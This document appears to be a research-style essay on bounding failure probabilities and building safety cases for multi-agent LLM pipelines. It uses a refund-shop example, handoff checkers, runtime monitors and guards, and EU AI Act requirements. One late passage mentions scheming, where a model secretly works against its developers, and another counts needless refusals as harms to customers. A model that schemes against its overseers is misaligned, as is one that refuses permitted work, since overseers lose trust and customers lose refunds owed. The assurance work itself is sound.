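A second approach starts with a range for each agent's failure probability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the method, HIP-LLM, which divides tasks into groups of similar difficulty and uses Bayesian inference to estimate a failure probability for each group. The assessor chooses a set of priors rather than a single one, which produces a range of estimates. Estimates for groups with few tests also use results from the other groups, and the operational profile determines each group's weight.

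Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended HIP-LLM to several agents. The team, mainly at the University of Hull, used a pipeline that looks up a chemical and returns the hazard statements listed for it by the European Chemicals Agency. Three models read the same saved page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority reports. A Bayesian network then combines the three ranges. The vote itself can also fail:

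P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) · Φ

Here v is the probability that the vote-counting software fails, and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. Adding models cannot reduce the system's probability of failure below v.

The team ran each model ten times on each of nine chemicals, two with a single hazard statement and seven with several. No model failed on the first group. The ranges below cover both groups, with the second making up 80% of assumed use, and v is 0.1%:

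| System | Failures on chemicals with several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote is much better than the weakest model and clearly better than the middle one, but not clearly better than the best. If the vote-counting software failed 5% of the time, the range for the vote would rise to 8.3–10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

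Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes a claim about reliability more defensible but does not necessarily make the system more reliable. By "defensible" they mean that an assessor can show how the estimate depends on each model, on the vote and on the pattern of use, and can name the evidence that would change it. The range calculated for the vote is narrower than the one for GPT-5-mini but lies higher, so the claim is more precise and the system may be worse. Much of the defensibility seems to come from the analysis, though, and a team could analyse a single agent just as openly.

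The vote failed only once, because of the voting software. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the vote could succeed only if the other two models agreed, and one of them left out a statement. The network did not include this rule for missing answers. The refund shop should test what its pipeline does when a checker doesn't answer.

The ranges greatly understate the uncertainty. They show how the average estimate changes with the prior, but leave out most of the uncertainty from having few tests. For GPT-5-mini's 70 runs without a failure on the second group, the range ends at 2.6%, while the ordinary 95% upper bound would be 4.2%. Those runs involved only seven chemicals, and if repeats of a chemical add no information, the bound is 35%. When the team repeated its analysis with chemicals instead of runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped widely.

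The calculation also gives too little weight to correlation. It includes a shared cause that makes all three models fail at once, but this cause can never be more frequent than the best model's failures. At that maximum, it raises the upper estimate for the second group only from 6.9% to 7.0%. The same three failure rates would allow 15.5% if the two better models never failed together but the weakest model failed whenever either of them did. In the test, the two weaker models failed on different chemicals, but with so few chemicals, that could easily be chance.

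### Testing the whole pipeline or its parts

End-to-end tests are usually better than separate evidence about the parts for bounding a new pipeline's failure probability, because they include every handoff, misunderstanding and correlation that occurs in the tested runs. Evidence about the parts is more useful for finding a fault or replacing an agent, as with the three safety layers.

Finding a fault from the final result can be hard. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, documents failed runs that finished without any error message. Language models also disagreed with each other when they judged the causes of failures from the final answers. If the shop knows only that a payment was wrong, it may be unable to tell whether the reading agent misreported the parcel or the deciding agent misapplied the policy.

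An example with the chain rule shows what can still hold after an agent is replaced. Suppose the shop runs 5,000 requests. The deciding agent makes 200 wrong decisions, and the checking agent, which can only approve or reject, catches all of them. With 97.5% confidence in each figure, at most 4.6% of decisions are wrong, and the checker misses at most 1.8% of those. Multiplying the unrounded bounds gives at most 0.084% wrong payments, with 95% confidence overall. This does not assume that the agents fail independently, because the checker's miss rate was measured on the deciding agent's real mistakes. The end-to-end bound from the same runs is lower, at 0.06%.

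Now the shop replaces the checking agent. Establishing a new end-to-end bound of 0.1% would take another 3,000 runs without a failure. But if the shop has stored the 200 wrong decisions exactly as the checker receives them, it can test the new checker on those. If the new checker also rejects all 200, the bound of 0.084% still holds. The shop would need a separate test to measure how many correct payments the new checker blocks.

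How much measurement composition saves depends on which agent changes. A new deciding agent would make different mistakes, so the 200 stored mistakes would no longer be representative. A new reading agent would change what the deciding agent receives, so the shop would have to measure both figures again. Composition saves the most when the replaced agent comes last and the shop has kept that agent's real inputs.

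### Checks at the handoffs

The shop can try to stop errors between agents as well as measure how they spread. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes recording every message, tool call and memory access in a trace and checking it against contracts. A contract can apply to a single step, such as banning the reading agent from using the payment tool, or to a sequence of steps, such as requiring a check shortly before any payment. The software reports the first step that breaks a contract, and developers can replay the run from the trace.

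Paduraru and colleagues also propose measuring how errors spread by the share of claims that later steps use even though no recorded evidence supports them. In the refund pipeline, "the parcel is lost" would count if no tracking result supported it and the deciding agent relied on it. Judging whether evidence supports a claim may require a language model, which can also make errors. The paper describes the method but reports no full experiment.

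Maat, which Elina built, has been tested in experiments. It checks each handoff against a stored set of facts and rules, such as contract limits and customer identities, without using a language model. In one demonstration, a pricing agent passed on a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%, and Maat stopped the handoff before the next agent could issue an invoice.

Elina tested it in six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and put errors into the data on purpose. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. An audit then found that several scoring programs had counted mistaken stops as successes. Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand and published corrected results. In the table, an unexplained stop is one that the corrected scoring could not attribute to a verified error:

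| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Change in score, leaving out unexplained stops | Change in score, counting them as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

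The fourth column overstates Maat's performance because it leaves out most of the runs that Maat stopped by mistake. The last column may understate it for a shop that passes stopped requests to a clerk, since the customer can still get the right refund. Of the 94 stops, 45 caught an error that Elina had inserted and 13 caught another real error. One was a justified request for help, and 35 were false alarms, or one for every five runs in which Maat could intervene.

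All 35 came from faults in Maat's own rules and software. In 22 cases, Maat had carried over a stricter setting from earlier trials and missed evidence that the agents had supplied. In eight, it treated a valid empty answer, such as "no known allergies", as missing information. Code that applies a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easier to find. Elina has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but not yet in new runs.

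In the refund pipeline, a check of this kind could catch a changed order number or a refund larger than the price. It could also catch the confusion over dates if the contract required one date format. It would miss a case where the reading agent had only assumed a parcel was lost, unless a rule required a tracking record as evidence. A check that crashes needs its own entry in the log, because counting unevaluated actions as compliant makes an agent look more reliable than it is, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out.

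To include a handoff check in a failure bound, the shop has to know how many bad handoffs get past it. The shop cannot learn this from how many handoffs the check stops, so clerks would have to examine a random sample of the handoffs that passed, as they do for payments the judge approved.

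## Using a failure bound in a safety case and a deployment decision

Even a sound failure bound doesn't settle whether the shop should let its pipeline pay refunds. An error rate of 0.1% might be fine for $5 vouchers and alarming for house purchases. The shop also needs the exposure, which is the number of runs, and the severity, which is the cost of one failure:

expected loss ≤ failure bound × exposure × severity

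Suppose tests of the invented pipeline bound the chance of a wrong payment at 0.05% for routine emails and 1% for emails with attachments. The shop receives 900 routine emails and 100 with attachments a day, and the proved cap keeps each wrong payment below $200. The shop should then expect at most 900 × 0.0005 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.45 wrong payments a day, costing less than $290.

The owner will tolerate an expected loss of $100 a day, so the shop can't deploy the pipeline as tested. To compare the alternatives, suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and needs three minutes to decide a refund from scratch. Checking one of the agents' decisions takes one minute and catches 90% of wrong payments. For simplicity, assume clerks who decide from scratch make no mistakes.

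| Option | Expected loss per day, at most | Clerks' time per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy as tested | $290 | $0 | $290 |
| Add a checkpoint: clerks check decisions on emails with attachments | $110 | $50 | $160 |
| Narrow the limits: clerks decide all emails with attachments | $90 | $150 | $240 |
| Refuse: clerks decide everything | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The checkpoint has the lowest total cost but narrowly fails to meet the owner's limit. The shop could combine the two middle options by letting the agents pay at most $100 on emails with attachments and giving larger claims to a clerk. If 20 of the 100 claims are larger, the expected loss falls to $100 and the total cost is $170.

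The bounds are the right figures for checking the $100 limit, because the owner wants to be fairly sure of staying within it. They are less suitable for comparing total costs, because the true failure rates are probably lower, in which case the table overstates the agents' costs.

### The cost of needless stops

A check is worth its cost only if p × d × s > c, where p is the failure probability, d the share of failures the check catches, s the severity and c the cost of checking. With the figures above, p has to exceed 0.5/(0.9 × 200), or about 0.28%. Each check costs 50 cents and saves, on average, at most $1.80 for an email with an attachment and 9 cents for a routine email. Checking all 900 routine emails would therefore cost $450 a day and save at most $81 on average.

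The shop might try a runtime monitor for the routine emails instead. Suppose the monitor stops half of the runs that would end in a wrong payment and 5% of the others. It would stop about 45 correct runs a day and prevent at most 0.225 wrong payments, or at least 200 needless stops for each wrong payment prevented. Passing the stopped runs to a clerk would cost $67.50 a day and save at most $45.

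Customers also have to wait. If one delayed customer in 50 stops buying from the shop, and each would have brought in $100 of profit, the delays cost the shop another $90 a day. If the software refused those requests instead of passing them on, the shop would be keeping money it owes to some of its customers.

### Who decides what is tolerable

The owner can reasonably set the limit for wrong payments because the owner loses the money. But an unjustified refusal harms the customer, who had no say. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that choosing a tolerable level of risk is a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that a public inquiry into nuclear safety in Britain led the national safety agency to publish how it makes such decisions.

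The tolerable level also depends on what causes the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that deaths caused by self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than those caused by human drivers. By that standard, even the large reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports might not be enough. The refund shop could start from its clerks' error rate, but customers may not forgive software for a mistake they would forgive in a person.

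It helps if whoever sets the limit is also liable for failures. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two names on a United Nations sanctions list because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank is liable for such a miss, not the software vendor, so the vendor has less reason to insist on a strict limit.

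### What an average can hide

Suppose one of the refund agents could also change the shop's payment settings, and in one run in a million it did so in a way that lost $200,000. The expected loss is 20 cents a run, the same as for a $200 mistake in one run in 1,000. But the shop can afford a $200 mistake every day, while a single loss of $200,000 might close it. As calculated earlier, the chance of such a failure within a year is 31%.

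A test of 3,000 runs would almost certainly miss the problem and show an average loss of zero. That average understates the risk, because 3,000 clean runs show only that the probability of failure is at most 0.1%. The expected loss could therefore be as high as 0.1% of $200,000, or $200 a run. Testing can't bring that bound down to a tolerable level at a reasonable cost, so the shop should take away the agent's access to the settings. In general, the shop needs a separate tolerable level for each size of loss.

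Failures can also cluster in time. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean one wrong payment a day, or one day in 1,000 on which every payment is wrong. On such a day the shop could lose nearly $200,000. A daily ceiling on total refunds, enforced by code, would limit the loss without changing the failure rate.

### The structure of a safety case

A safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it, is a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Suppose the shop keeps emails with attachments away from the agents, since this option doesn't depend on how carefully clerks check. Its main claim is that the expected loss from wrong payments is below $100 a day, and it rests on four others:

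- No payment reaches $200. The evidence is a machine-checked proof about the payment code.
- At most 0.05% of routine emails lead to a wrong payment. The evidence is a test of 6,000 runs without a failure, which supports this bound with 95% confidence.
- The agents handle at most 900 emails a day. The evidence is a limit in the code.
- Emails with attachments never reach the agents. The evidence is a test of the code that sorts the emails.

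If all four claims are true, the main claim must be true, because 900 × 0.0005 × $200 is $90. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for this kind of strict deduction in Assurance 2.0, their method for building such cases. The failure bound supplies only one of the four claims, and converting it into a dollar amount requires the other three.

Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what they want to conclude. The judge found no wrong payments in the shop's 6,000 test runs. The shop wants to conclude that at most 0.05% of future routine emails will lead to one. The zero-failure formula supports that conclusion only if the test emails resembled real ones, the runs were independent, the judge noticed wrong payments, and the model has not changed. Each condition is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

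Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in this work. They therefore ask people to write down doubts, which they call defeaters, and attach them to the claims they threaten. By the end, the team must have refuted each doubt or accepted it as a residual risk. The refund case might contain these:

| Doubt | Evidence against it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
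| Real emails are harder than the test emails | Clerks find few errors in a random sample of live payments | A new kind of email that the sample has not yet included |
| The judge missed wrong payments | It caught the errors that testers planted | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| The provider has replaced the model | Its answers to fixed prompts are unchanged | A replacement since the last check |
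| "Wrong payment" leaves out a serious harm, such as leaking an address | A separate analysis of what could go wrong | Harms that nobody imagined |

The last doubt concerns what the shop chose to count. No number of test runs can answer it.

### When doubt outweighs the bound

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assurance case should show how safe the system is and how confident one can be in that assessment. The shop could express its confidence by estimating the probability of each problem that would undermine its claim. It might allow 5% for a lucky test, 3% for unrepresentative emails, 2% for errors by the judge and 1% for an unnoticed change of model. Only the 5% comes from a formula, and the rest are opinions. The chance that at least one of these problems is present is at most the sum of these figures, 11%, so the shop can be at least 89% confident in its bound.

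Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues showed in 2011 what such doubt can do to the failure probability. If someone believes with probability 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and knows nothing about the rate otherwise, then the probability that the next run fails is at most

x + y − xy

The worst case assumes that if the bound is wrong, the system fails every time. Here the doubt about the bound, x, is 11% and the bound, y, is 0.05%, so the worst-case probability of failure is about 11%, nearly all of it from the doubt. Running ten times as many tests and using them to lower the bound to 0.005% would still leave that probability at about 11%.

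That is far too pessimistic for refunds, because the shop would notice within an hour if every payment were wrong. A more realistic danger is a true error rate of, say, 5%, at which the pipeline would make 45 wrong payments and lose up to $9,000 a day. If clerks checked 50 random payments a day, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error on the first day. Launching with 100 emails a day would reduce the loss further.

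Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether it can be reversed. The shop can stop the pipeline and correct some of the payments. It can't take back a leaked file, so for that failure it needs either much more confidence or an agent without access to the file.

### The dispute over numbers

Researchers disagree about how far this approach extends. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) aims for high-assurance quantitative guarantees based on a formal safety specification, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Assessors list the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how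 each could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

The usual version of this method combines the known failure rates of components. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that a neural network has no such components and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed, so they use bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. They mainly argue that outsiders can't check current assessments, because these rely on selective tests and unwritten assumptions. If assessors have to choose a band and write down their reasons, critics can challenge both.

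But a list of pathways covers only the harms someone has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes this objection to the classical method, which assumes that engineers can largely specify failure modes in advance. Guarantees based on a world model have a similar weakness. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that a bound on harm proposed by Bengio and colleagues no longer holds if none of the theories the system considers describes the world correctly. Checking that at least one theory is correct is about as hard as the original safety problem when the system is used across open-ended domains.

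This objection is weak against the refund bound, because the shop has defined its failure event and can count failures without a theory of how the agents work. The objection is serious for a frontier model (one of the most capable general models), because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, but they dispute that testing an AI model can justify a strict bound. They call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and say it includes only three of the eight steps of traditional safety engineering. The missing steps include finding the hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them.

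They argue that those steps are the ones that fail in practice. No accident of a modern aircraft, they say, has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. The causes lay in the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor. A refund shop would make the same mistake if it measured wrong payments perfectly but never considered leaked addresses.

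Their alternative is to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can fully understand. They also prefer arguments based on a system's design to arguments based on probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and that is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely.

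The best objection to relying on guards is that a guard needs a rule it can check. The $200 cap is an excellent guard, but no simple component can tell whether a customer deserves a refund. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need AI themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road. Their advice works well for the refund pipeline, where code can limit the damage and measurement can cover the remaining risk. It is harder to follow for a frontier model, because the developer doesn't know which products will use it, though companies that build those products can still add guards.

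Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, doubts that the engineers' toolkit is ready for advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, he argues that anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable system immediately meets the unsolved scientific problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they behave. For example, safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for things they can't control.

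The boundary of the refund pipeline is easy to draw. The agents, payment code and clerks are inside, and the customers and carrier are outside. A boundary would be much harder to draw around an agent that can write and run its own software, persuade people to act for it, or start copies of itself elsewhere.

One reply to Long is that engineering has often come before the science. People built boats, bridges and mines long before they fully understood them, and learned from the ones that failed. Learning this way works only where people can survive the failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it doesn't directly apply when the harm would be irreversible. Another reply is to apply the methods to a specific deployment instead of to intelligence in general. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a coding agent that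 a developer uses internally. That makes the boundary easier to draw, but doesn't show that it would hold against a much more capable agent.

A safety case for a frontier model can allow some errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) rests on four claims about a model trained by debate: that it has become good at debating, that this makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that some errors are acceptable in the setting where it is used. The last claim plays the same role as the owner's $100 limit. According to the paper, the argument would become compelling only if researchers solved several open problems.

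An opinion about the odds doesn't amount to such a case either. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* discusses scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that a particular model isn't scheming, yet have no way to tell whether it is. The refund shop's 95% comes from a procedure that the shop can repeat, while the 80% is a judgement about a single unknown fact. Such judgements, and the bands of Wisakanto and colleagues, are useful for comparing risks and exposing assumptions, but on their own they are too weak to justify deploying a system whose worst failure can't be undone.

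### What European law requires

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two quantities used in the shop's calculation. Among the systems it allows, the Act sets the strictest rules for those it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

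The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows that the Act requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but the Act does not specify a threshold, a confidence level or how much risk is acceptable. A failure bound of 0.1% with 95% confidence, fixed before the tests begin, would have the right form, but someone would still have to judge whether 0.1% is strict enough.

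Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and how the provider measured them. A compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, leaves assessors to judge in context whether an accuracy threshold is suitable.

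These rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them, partly because standards were missing. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirements, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management. The others are still in development.

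The refund pipeline would probably not fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the eight high-risk areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not shop refunds. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications with few or no obligations under the Act. If the same three agents decided claims for public benefits instead, the pipeline would probably count as high-risk.

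### Industry standards and developers' own rules

Standards for vehicles come closer to what the shop would need. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for reliability. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and leaves developers to derive safety requirements for their own systems. Neither is meant for office agents. Tuan and Sanyal wrote in June 2026 that agents in regulated businesses had no equivalent of the established standards for software in aircraft, medical devices and cars.

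They propose a certificate for one version of an agent within a stated envelope of permissions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and autonomy. The verdict can be approved, conditional or rejected, and a conditional verdict would suit the shop's choice to narrow the limits. But the test scenarios that their method generated covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements in their study. Coverage of requirements is also not a failure probability, so an agent could pass every scenario and still have no bound on how likely it is to fail.

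Leading developers of AI models write their own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the corporate and national frameworks they examined relied on weak forms of assurance, such as having testers attack the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, published in October 2025, described the risk in words, as very low but not completely negligible.

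Developers publish failure rates for particular tests, such as the attack success rates in Anthropic's system cards. To turn these rates into a probability of harm, they would also need to estimate how often attackers will try and how much damage a successful attack will do. The refund shop can look up its exposure in its order records and limit severity in code, but a frontier developer has to estimate both for people and products it has never seen.
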